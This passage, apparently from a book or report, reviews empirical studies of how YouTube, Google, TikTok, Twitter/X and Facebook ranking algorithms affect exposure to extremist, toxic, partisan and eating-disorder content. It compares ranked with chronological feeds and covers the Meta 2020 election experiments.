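Before building the counterfactual bots, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) searched browsing records for signs that YouTube was leading people to extremist videos. Their paper, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, covers 309,813 Americans in Nielsen's desktop panel who visited YouTube between January 2016 and December 2019. They sorted 974 political channels into five groups running from far left to far right and a sixth, "anti-woke" group opposed to progressive politics on race and identity.

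In an average month, about 335,000 Americans watched at least one far-right video. Far-right channels' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 per cent in 2016 to 0.30 per cent in 2019, even though their core audience shrank slightly after late 2016. The researchers looked at the page each person had visited just before each video to find out how they reached it.

| Previous page | Far-right videos | Left-leaning videos | Centrist videos |
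|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 40% | 32% |
| YouTube homepage | 8% | 11% | 9% |
| Search | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| A channel's own page | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Another website | 41% | 34% | 40% |
| Other | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues stress that nearly two thirds of far-right views did not follow another video. But those include views that came from the homepage, which also consists largely of recommendations. Together, the homepage and other videos preceded 44 per cent of far-right views, 51 per cent of left-leaning ones and 41 per cent of centrist ones. Recommendations may therefore have led to a large minority of far-right views, but there is little sign that they accounted for a larger share of views for far-right channels than for ordinary political ones.

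Far-right videos did not become more common as a session went on, and in long sessions they were slightly more common near the beginning. This is evidence against a slide towards extremism within a session, but it can't rule out a slower one, since 80 per cent of sessions consisted of a single video. In monthly records, which are more useful for detecting a slower slide, only about 2 per cent of those who mainly watched anti-woke channels in one month had moved to the far-right group by the next. People in the far-right group were also three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, which suggests that many of them had a taste for such material that didn't depend on YouTube.

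After people watched four far-right videos in one session, their daily far-right viewing rose by about 31 seconds more than that of similar people who had never watched more than one in a session. This is compatible with the taste loop, in which viewing strengthens the taste for more. But the comparison was not randomised, so the binge may have reflected a growing interest rather than caused it.

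Nielsen's records do not include the recommendations that people ignored. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist*, recorded them with a browser extension that saved about 18 recommendations from each video page. The extension ran on the computers of 1,181 American adults from 21 July to 31 December 2020, for a median of 133 days. They used experts' lists to identify 290 extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists, and 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The alternative list is broad and includes Joe Rogan's channel, which made up 21.8 per cent of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

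Only 6 per cent of participants watched any extremist video, and 15 per cent watched any alternative one. Just 0.6 per cent of participants, about seven people, accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. That is enough to show that a tiny minority does most of the viewing, but too few people to learn much about who they are. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 per cent of the views. About half the views of each kind of channel came from outside YouTube, compared with 41 or 42 per cent for other videos.

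Chen and colleagues defined a "rabbit hole" strictly, as following a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened in 0.01 per cent of video visits, but 3 per cent of participants did it at least once, and 1 per cent reached an extremist channel that way. Rabbit holes therefore look rarer when counted by visits than by participants. Among 100 million viewers, 3 per cent would be three million people. The researchers regard their figures as lower bounds, partly because the extension did not cover phones.

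The definition also leaves out what happens to people who are already interested. On the pages of extremist videos, 54.3 per cent of recommendations led to alternative or extremist channels, as did 73.8 per cent of the recommendations that viewers followed. People who subscribed to no extremist channel rarely followed recommendations to extremist videos, but there were so many of these people that they accounted for 51 per cent of the times anyone did.

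### Results shown and results chosen on Google

Google Search users choose what to search for before the system shows them any results. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to save the result pages of 276 Americans around the 2018 election and 459 in 2020. They scored each news site from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared only by Republicans), and measured the gap in these scores between strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

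In 2020 the gap was 0.037 for the results Google showed, 0.096 for the results people followed and 0.134 for all the news sites they visited. The gaps in 2018 were larger but in the same order. Differences in what people searched for and in characteristics such as age largely explained the small gap in the results shown. Unreliable news sites appeared on 0.72 per cent of the average participant's result pages in 2020, but made up 2.03 per cent of the results they followed. Google users therefore chose more partisan and less reliable news than the search engine showed them.

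Such a comparison cannot show that a system does not amplify, because anyone with a preference will choose a more slanted selection than the one they are shown. In the earlier example, the woman's ranked feed is 12 per cent hostile. She reacts to hostile posts twice as often as to others, so they make up 21 per cent of her reactions. A researcher with her records would correctly report that she chose a higher share of hostile posts than the platform showed her. Yet the hostile share of her ranked feed is still more than twice that of her chronological one.

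The Google and YouTube records show that people want some of this material, but they don't show what people would have seen under a different ranking. The Facebook studies come closer to showing this because their logs include the posts available before ranking.

### The case that demand drives exposure

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument that recommenders reflect what users do, in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. They reviewed research on false and extremist content and argued that average exposure is low, that a small group with a strong interest in such content accounts for most of it, and that users' demand matters more than algorithms. Three of the five authors had worked on the YouTube studies above, which supply much of the evidence about demand.

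Budak and colleagues begin with exposure figures that are reported without the total amount of content people saw. For example, Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up only 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000. Untrustworthy sites accounted for 5.9 per cent of Americans' visits to news sites around that election. Americans estimate that 65 per cent of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

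Counts of likes and shares can also mislead, because what people share in public differs from what they read in private. In one American study of Facebook that the review cites, fake news sites received 7.0 per cent of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times. In representative data, the figure was 2.5 per cent.

A minority of users gets most of the exposure to harmful content. During the 2016 campaign, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites. Budak and colleagues argue that such people look for this material wherever they can find it, and one of them, David Rothschild, told the Annenberg School of Communications that "algorithms reflect demand". When the far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users' consumption of fringe content did not measurably fall,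 because they moved to similar sites. Budak's review also cites the counterfactual bots, which encountered less partisan videos than the people they copied, and a 2020 Facebook experiment whose design other researchers have criticised.

The argument is a good answer to the claim that the typical American feed is full of lies, but a weaker account of the people who do see a lot of harmful content. Suppose harmful posts make up 0.5 per cent of everything a platform shows, and 1 per cent of users receive 80 per cent of them. If everyone views the same amount, harmful posts fill 40 per cent of those users' feeds and 0.1 per cent of everyone else's. Budak and colleagues accept this point. They want platforms to publish figures for their most exposed users and to take responsibility for the tools that help extremist channels reach and profit from their audiences.

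A greater difficulty is that past recommendations may have created present demand. Chen and colleagues have some evidence that the preference came first. They measured hostile sexism in 2018 and viewing in 2020, and estimated that someone at the top of the sexism scale watched 51 minutes of extremist video a week, compared with about five seconds for someone at the bottom. But YouTube had been recommending videos for years before the 2018 survey, and made major changes to its recommendation system only in 2019. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the older system may have introduced people to extremist channels and increased their resentment.

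Subscriptions are ambiguous in the same way, because users may have first found what they subscribe to through recommendations. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a 2025 paper, points out that the evidence on subscriptions does not rule this out. Budak and colleagues concede that feedback loops make it hard to separate the effect of demand from that of algorithms. They have good evidence that demand exists and extends beyond any one platform, but their claim that it is the most important factor goes further than the records can support.

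The evidence also covers only some platforms, countries and harms. Most of it comes from desktop computers and the years before 2021, when short-video feeds were less important. Researchers usually rate whole websites or channels, though unreliable sites also publish true articles. Budak and colleagues expect exposure to be higher outside the United States and Western Europe. They report that only 13 per cent of the hours Facebook spent finding and removing false or misleading content in 2020 went to countries other than the United States. They also leave out effects on mental health, which are the main worry about TikTok.

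### How much of a TikTok feed follows from behaviour

Researchers can use files donated by TikTok users to measure how many videos in a feed have any visible link to what the user did before. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used files from 347 people, covering 9.2 million views, and analyzed the first 1,000 videos seen by each of the 220 people with long enough histories.

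They labelled a video "exploit" if it seemed to build on the user's known interests and "explore" if it didn't. A video counted as exploit if it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end, or if it came from the same creator as a recent video. Similar rules covered favourites and follows.

Just over half the videos in the real feeds counted as exploit. Popular hashtags produce some matches by accident, so the researchers shuffled videos between users and found an exploit rate of about 20 per cent. Five automated accounts that behaved at random had a rate of 31 per cent. Allowing for accidental matches, Vombatkere and colleagues estimate that TikTok chose 30 to 50 per cent of videos based on users' interests. The exploit rate levelled off after about 100 videos, so the feeds did not keep narrowing over the first 1,000.

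So at least half of what these people saw had no visible connection with their earlier behaviour. TikTok makes many guesses of its own, so a feed like this doesn't only reflect users' choices. These guesses aren't necessarily harmful, and some may be based on signals that hashtags don't capture, such as how long the user watched a video before leaving it.

The most personalised quarter of users liked 14 per cent of the videos they saw, and 30 per cent of the videos came from accounts they followed. For the least personalised quarter, the figures were 3 per cent and 2 per cent. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes and follows drive personalisation, but this is partly circular because their labelling rules already use likes and follows.

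This pattern may have changed. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* repeated the measurement with automated accounts in 2025 and found that the accounts' behaviour explained fewer of the videos they were shown, especially when that behaviour was following other users. TikTok seemed to try out more varied videos at the start, then strongly favour those that matched an account's inferred interests after roughly 1,000 videos. The donated histories in the earlier study stopped at about that point.

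### Eating disorders and the videos TikTok delivers

Matching hashtags does not show whether a feed harms the person watching it. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without, more than 370 videos per person per day. The researchers looked for videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and for "toxic" ones resembling material that promotes anorexia.

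The feeds of people with eating disorders contained 146 per cent more appearance videos, 335 per cent more dieting videos, 142 per cent more exercise videos and 4,343 per cent more toxic videos than the feeds of people without them, according to the study's abstract, as quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*. The last figure means that toxic videos were about 44 times as likely to appear. Its practical importance depends on how rare they were in the other group. If one video in 10,000 was toxic there, a person without an eating disorder who was shown 10,000 videos a month would see about one toxic video, and a person with an eating disorder would see about 44. People whose feeds were more skewed towards the four kinds of video also tended to have more severe symptoms.

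Because people with eating disorders may use TikTok differently, the study also compared how likely people were to like the videos they received. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a 2026 review, reports that the skew in which videos TikTok delivered was independent of explicit likes. If likes show what people want, this is evidence that TikTok gave vulnerable users more of this material than they wanted.

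The feed might still reflect these users' behaviour as a whole, because a like is only one form of choice. TikTok also uses viewing time to recommend videos, and someone may watch a dieting video to the end without wanting to endorse it. The same review cites work by Dondzilo and colleagues in which engaging with appearance-related videos predicted receiving more of them.

In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, young people with eating disorders described watching a single video and then being unable to get away from others like it. Some said they watched out of morbid curiosity. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, published in February 2026, reports interviews with 31 British adults with eating disorders. They looked for videos about recovery, but their feeds showed them diet content, although some also found support. Interviews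 can't show how common these experiences are, but the people interviewed said they wanted less of what their viewing brought them.

The month of data also leaves open whether the skewed feeds made people's symptoms worse or the symptoms led people to watch videos that skewed their feeds. Both could be happening in a feedback loop. The University of Melbourne's *TikTok use among people with and without eating disorders* describes a 2025 follow-up project in which the same research group examines how such data change over time.

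## Comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds for the same users

TikTok users' files show which videos the app played, but not which ones it would have played to the same people under a different ranking. Researchers can find this out on X, which offers both a ranked feed and a chronological one, by collecting both from the same user at the same moment. The accounts the user follows, the user's history and the day's news are the same for both feeds, so if one feed is angrier, the difference must come from the ranking or from the posts the ranked feed adds from accounts the user doesn't follow.

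### Twitter's control group

The largest comparison, from Twitter itself, compared two groups of people instead of two feeds for each person. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users worldwide on the chronological one. Huszár and colleagues compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4 per cent of all other users. Individual differences average out in groups of this size. The control group had also never had the ranked feed, so its members had not used it to find accounts to follow, an advantage that later studies lacked.

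The researchers studied tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between 1 April and 15 August 2020. They measured how much more likely people with the ranked feed were to encounter a party's tweets. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In Canada the gain was 43 per cent for the Liberals and 167 per cent for the Conservatives, and in the United Kingdom it was 112 per cent for Labour and 176 per cent for the Conservatives. The main party of the right also gained significantly more than its rival on the left in France, Japan, Spain and the United States. Germany was the only country without a significant difference.

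Holding office did not explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed Britain but were in opposition in Canada. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that ranking favours the extremes. But partisan American news outlets gained more than neutral ones. Whether right-leaning outlets gained more than left-leaning ones depended partly on which of two published ratings of media bias the researchers used.

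A politician's party does not indicate whether a tweet is harmful, so the study is relevant to this debate mainly because it raises the question of what causes amplification. Huszár and colleagues could not determine the cause. They suggested that parties may use Twitter in different ways. If so, a party whose tweets draw more reactions would gain more from ranking. When Twitter announced the results, it called the cause "a significantly more difficult question to answer" than whether amplification occurs.

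### Toxic tweets in French feeds

Outsiders can make a similar comparison without Twitter's help. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, recruited French volunteers through newspapers, radio and online adverts. A browser extension recorded the tweets that appeared on the volunteers' desktop screens, and the researchers separately collected what the accounts they followed had published. They then calculated

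A = (toxic tweets shown / toxic tweets published) ÷ (all tweets shown / all tweets published) − 1

counting only tweets from accounts the volunteer followed. Posts from strangers, which made up about 37 per cent of the feeds, therefore can't affect the result.

About 2.2 per cent of the tweets from followed accounts were toxic, meaning that they contained insults, threats or obscenities. In January and February 2023, the toxic share of tweets on volunteers' screens was 49 per cent higher, at about 3.3 per cent. This proportional increase varied a good deal between volunteers, but it was not significantly related to how many toxic tweets the accounts they followed had published.

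Toxic tweets drew more than twice as many replies and likes per view as other tweets, and Bouchaud and colleagues think the system favoured them for that reason. But tweets with the highest reply rates, above 1.67 replies per 100 views, hardly appeared in the feeds. The researchers suggest that Twitter stopped recommending popular tweets to make room for new ones. Another possible reason is that a tweet few people see needs only a reply or two to reach a high rate.

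The feeds also differed politically from people's follow lists. Ranking raised the share of tweets from like-minded accounts by 22 per cent for far-left volunteers and 21 per cent for centre-left ones. For centre-right volunteers, it lowered that share by 24 per cent and raised the share from accounts further to the right by 88 per cent, although this group had only 33 people. Far-right tweets were between 1.9 and 4.2 times as common among tweets from accounts people did not follow as among tweets from accounts they followed. People volunteered partly because they were promised a personal report on their feed's political diversity, so these effects may differ in size among French Twitter users in general.

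### Asking users about each tweet

Some of the French volunteers may have wanted the toxic tweets. Milli and colleagues addressed this possibility in their own study by asking participants whether they wanted the tweets. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

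Participants then answered questions about every tweet, in random order and without being told which feed it came from. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy its author was, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered the tweet political, they also judged its slant, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. People could take part up to four times, and Milli and colleagues collected 1,730 completed surveys. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds.

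For each question, the size of the effect is

d = average of (Rᵤ − Cᵤ) / SD(Cᵤ)

where Rᵤ and Cᵤ are the average answers that user u gave for the ranked and the chronological tweets, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much users' chronological feeds differ from one another.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Author's anxiety | 0.23 | |
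| Author's sadness | 0.22 | |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | |
| Hostility to the other side | 0.24 | |
| Reader's anger | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | 0.08 | |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | 0.06 | −0.18 |

All these effects are statistically significant. If 100 users were lined up by how angry their chronological feeds are, and the differences followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would move the middle user to about 68th place. In similar lineups, the effect on hostility would move the middle user to about 59th place, and the effect on feelings about the other side would move them to about 43rd. These shifts are moderate, but they came from the top ten tweets of a feed that many people open every day.

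The researchers counted every non-political tweet as free of hostility, so average hostility could rise simply because the feed contained more politics. That can't explain the rise in anger, because the effect was larger among political tweets alone. Twitter's ranking selected angrier political tweets, and perhaps more political tweets too.

On Twitter in 2023, readers reported more happiness with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry. They reasoned that platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back, and that people come back to things that make them feel good. Clegg made much the same argument when he said that Facebook had no long-term reason to hold its users with polarising material.

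The last row of the table matters most for whether ranking reflects users. Users liked the ranked feed very slightly better than the chronological one overall, so Twitter's ranking did not ignore what they wanted. But it served them worse on politics, where the tweets it chose were also angriest. In internal experiments, Twitter had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that users preferred the ranked feed and missed that they disliked its choice of political tweets.

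People who enjoy political arguments may not admit it in a survey, and economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over stated preferences for this reason. This objection is weaker here because participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users, although most of the political effects also held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately.

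### Which accounts gained

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) partly answered the question that Huszár and colleagues left open. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, they used the same data to work out which accounts reached more people in the ranked feed. To balance the sample, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones.

Ranking made right-leaning accounts more visible and left-leaning ones less visible. Right-leaning accounts appeared in Democrats' ranked feeds about twice as often as those users' follow lists would predict, and in Republicans' ranked feeds 13 per cent more often than predicted. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, gained the most visibility. His tweets appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. Platformer had reported on 14 February, during the data collection, that he had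 created a special system to show users his tweets first. The accounts that lost the most visibility included The Onion, the Associated Press and The New York Times.

Efstratiou and colleagues then looked at what the accounts that gained exposure had in common. They used an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to label whether each tweet stirred up conflict. On average, such tweets made up 30 per cent of posts by right-leaning accounts, 22 per cent of those by left-leaning accounts and 12 per cent of those by neutral ones. Musk had also replied to or retweeted 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected by chance, and 28 left-leaning ones, about half as many as expected. Accounts gained exposure if they posted more conflict-stirring tweets or if Musk had interacted with them. After the researchers accounted for these and other differences, such as verification, right-leaning accounts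 no longer had an advantage.

That supports the idea that the algorithm promoted a style of posting that was more common on the right. But style doesn't explain the whole political difference, because left-leaning accounts were still at a disadvantage to neutral ones after the same adjustment. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since Musk may have replied to some accounts because the ranked feed was already showing them widely. And his attention can't explain the advantage for the right that Huszár and colleagues found for 2020, though provocative posts might.

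### A feed built from stated preferences

If users disliked the political tweets that ranking selected, one remedy would be to rank tweets by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the tweets their participants had already rated. They scored a tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed, with ties broken at random.

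Because the two original feeds overlapped, the pool contained only about 18 different tweets per survey, so the simulation did little more than remove the eight that the user liked least. Even so, the simulated feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility between the political sides than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness.

The drawback is that the simulated feed was more one-sided. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. If a Democrat says no to a tweet insulting Democrats and yes to one insulting Republicans, for example, her feed becomes less hostile on average but more one-sided. The simulated feed did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how its tweets made readers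 feel about either side.

When the researchers changed the rule to break ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. Tie-breaking affects much of the feed because there are only three possible scores, so many tweets tie. The simulation may also overstate the drawback, because Twitter's ranking had picked about half the pool, and a real platform could draw on far more posts, including civil ones from political opponents.

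Asking about one tweet at a time may be part of the difficulty. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that young adults distinguished the news that draws the most engagement from the news an ideal feed would put first. They judged their feeds as a whole, weighing the balance and diversity of views. A person might therefore reject nearly every tweet from the other side and still want a feed that contained some.

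### Posts that clash with users' values

A platform could ask users once what they value instead of asking about every post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people on X set the values they wanted their feeds to express, and found no correlation between the resulting order of posts and X's original order. A larger study suggests that X's ranking ran slightly counter to users' values.

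Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the For You and Following feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. The participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. An AI model trained on human judgements rated how strongly each post expressed the same values. The researchers then tested which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed. Like the French audit, this comparison leaves out strangers' posts.

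Posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society were more likely to get through. Posts about caring, dependability and concern for others were less likely to. To compare this with what people value, the researchers used a rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is 19, the number of values, and d is the difference between a value's place in the user's own ranking and its place in the other ranking. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 on average if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

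| Compared with the user's own values | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.302 | | |
| Values that the ranking boosts | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values that the ranking boosts, repeat study | | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts the users liked | | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the users reposted | | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the users replied to | | −0.070 | 0.056 |

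People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, and Democrats and Republicans did so equally. X's ranking then favoured posts that clashed mildly with those values. The correlations imply that a value's place in a user's own ranking typically differed by about 6.5 places from its place in the posts of followed accounts, and by 8.3 places from its place in the posts X boosted. If the rankings were unrelated, the typical difference would be 7.7 places. X's ranking therefore matched users' values slightly less well than an unrelated order would have, and considerably less well than the order implied by their follows.

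The difference between the parties held up in the preregistered repeat study, but the misalignment for Republicans turned into a slight match. The safest reading is that X's ranking in late 2024 went against the values of Democrats and was roughly neutral towards those of Republicans.

### Angry replies read as interest

Epstein and colleagues think replies explain much of this. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply in order to object. Suppose a user answers a post about immigration with "this is a disgrace". The system records a reply, and the model learns that this user replies to posts of this kind. The model may be quite accurate in predicting another reply, but the scoring formula wrongly ignores the reply's tone. The user then sees more such posts and objects to some of them, which the system treats as further signs of interest. The most recent weights published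 at the time of the study dated from 2023 and heavily favoured replies.

The theory fits the party difference, since only Democrats tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values. But the evidence for it is thin. The researchers recorded 961 reactions from 149 people in the 24 hours after collecting the feeds, and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8 per cent) were replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

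Some of the party gap could also have a simpler explanation, which is that X's ranking favours certain values for everyone. The estimates of which values X boosts come from a regression across all participants' feeds, so the correlations compare each person's values with what X boosts in general. If the ranking favours posts about tradition and rules, it will suit people who prize tradition more than it suits people who prize care for others, whether or not their own replies have steered their feeds. The researchers also found that reactions across the whole platform matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Democrats' feeds may therefore have reflected other people's enthusiasm as well as their own anger.

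Some accounts of the study claim more than its data support. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But users from both parties were more likely to like and repost content they agreed with, and likes and reposts were far more common than replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes the boosted posts as ragebait, meaning posts designed to make people angry. The study measured the values in posts, not whether the posts were designed to anger people or whether readers were angry.

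### X's response

X gave no formal response, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 18 August 2026 that the finding was "no longer true", in a post quoted by Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. He agreed with much of the diagnosis, saying that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait and that X had known angry replies brought people more of it. He said that in July X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts from a user's friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

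The earlier example of a calm post and a provoking one shows the effect of such a boost. With the weights X published in August, the calm post scored 0.085 and the provoking one 0.18. If a friend wrote the calm post, and the boost multiplies the reply weight of 5.0, the post's 0.5% chance of a reply adds 0.375 points instead of 0.025. Its total rises to 0.435 and it ranks first, although the user's predicted reactions haven't changed. If Bier's figure is right, X removed most of the ragebait by changing one number, so whatever demand users had for ragebait did not oblige X to supply it.

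Bier published no data with his claim, and Engadget's reporter wrote that their own feed suggested otherwise. A count in *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi) gives some support to the idea that friends became more visible. After Bier announced a tweak to show people more posts from mutual follows, posts from accounts the user followed made up 37 per cent of the first 300 items in one For You feed, up from 27 per cent. The count covered only that feed and did not measure how angry the posts were. Nobody has yet repeated the value study on the new ranking.

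### One moment, ten tweets

Comparing a user's two feeds shows how the platform ranked posts on one day, and the result can change within weeks. Bouchaud and colleagues put the amplification of toxic tweets at 32 per cent for the month to 9 January 2023. It was 49 per cent in the period that began five days later. Twitter may have changed its ranking, or the difference may come from the volunteers, since the earlier figure is based on 101 people. The feeds in these studies also all predate the system that X published in 2026, as do the ranked and chronological feeds that Morosini and colleagues tested with AI agents in late 2024.

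How far down the feed a study samples also matters. Milli's participants judged the first ten tweets, while the French volunteers viewed about 30 in a typical session. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) came closer to ordinary use by recording every tweet that scrolled into view in people's browsers. It then randomly assigned participants to use one of X's two feeds instead of rating samples from it.

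Milli and colleagues acknowledge that comparing both feeds for the same person doesn't remove the influence of earlier rankings on the chronological feed. Their figure of 0.47 for anger therefore probably understates the difference ranking has made over the years.

The effect on people is harder to judge. Participants reported how they felt about the other side immediately after reading each tweet. Their reactions could fade within hours, or small reactions could accumulate over thousands of tweets. Comparing two feeds collected at one moment can't show which happens. To find out, researchers have to change what people see for weeks and then measure their attitudes. A team did this in an experiment on X and found lasting political effects, according to Nature Asia (2026).

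## Experiments that switch the algorithm on or off

In 2020, Meta let academics change what Facebook and Instagram users saw during the American presidential election, and they found no detectable effect on political attitudes. The 2023 experiment on X did change people's opinions, but only when researchers switched the ranking algorithm on. The Meta experiment switched it off, so the two results don't contradict each other.

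Seventeen academics worked with Meta researchers on the 2020 project. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over the papers, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who observed the project from outside, thought Meta's influence over the agenda had reduced the academics' independence, but he still called the studies rigorous and transparent (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

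### Three months on a chronological feed

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on American adults recruited through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group had chronological feeds and the rest kept their ranked ones. Participants answered up to five surveys. The researchers expected chronological feeds to reduce polarization but leave people less informed about the campaign and less politically active.

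Participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platforms each day than the average American monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, so the chronological feed reduced time spent by about a fifth. Some of that time went to competitors' ranked feeds. Iyer reports that the chronological group spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok, or 2.19 hours over the whole study, and 20 per cent more on YouTube, or 5.63 hours.

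The table shows how the content of Facebook feeds changed. The last column shows amplification, calculated using the earlier formula with the chronological feed as the baseline.

| Facebook, late 2020 | Average share of feed | Change with chronological feed | Amplification by ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 13.5% | +15.2% | −13% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | −41% |
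| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | −43% | +75% |

Facebook's ranking amplified uncivil posts but reduced posts from untrustworthy sources. In every 1,000 posts, the ranked feed had about 14 more uncivil posts than the chronological feed and about 18 fewer from untrustworthy sources. A post counted as uncivil if a classifier labelled it uncivil or it contained a slur, and a source counted as untrustworthy if it had two or more reports against it. On Instagram, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 22.1 per cent but did not lower the share of uncivil posts.

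The results probably split because Facebook's ranked feed both predicts engagement and lowers posts from sources the company considers untrustworthy. Chronological order removes both the predictions and this penalty. The experiment therefore compared Facebook's whole ranking system with chronological order, and can't show what engagement-based ranking would do without the penalties.

After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, polarization over issues, political knowledge or turnout. The project's leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why. Possible explanations are that three months was too short, that the platforms had already been around for years, and that people also get political information elsewhere.

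### Fewer reshares and fewer like-minded posts

In one of two companion experiments on Facebook, each of which changed a single feature of the feed, researchers removed every post that a friend, page or group had reshared. About 1.3 per cent of people who saw the invitation agreed to take part. Without reshares, the political share of the feed fell by nearly 20 per cent, political news by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent, according to the University of Texas at Austin. Participants also knew less about the news, because reshares had brought them reliable reporting as well as rumours. Their political attitudes did not change significantly.

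The other experiment tested whether Facebook polarizes people by surrounding them with others who agree with them. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a participant's politics, including posts that weren't about politics. Among 23,377 users, these like-minded sources made up 36.2 per cent of the feed in the treatment group, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. Politically mixed sources filled most of the freed space, and sources with opposing politics filled only a little. Participants in the treatment group also saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation.

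People then reacted to a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests that their liking for such posts did not depend on seeing many of them. Eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, showed no detectable change. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, but not smaller ones. If 100 people were lined up by attitude, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move the middle person by about five places.

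### Sixty-three emergency changes

The ranked feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison differed from Facebook's usual one because the company made 63 temporary changes around the election, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The 2023 paper did not report these changes, known as "break glass" measures. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that the measures altered the control condition during the experiment, so readers may wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation.

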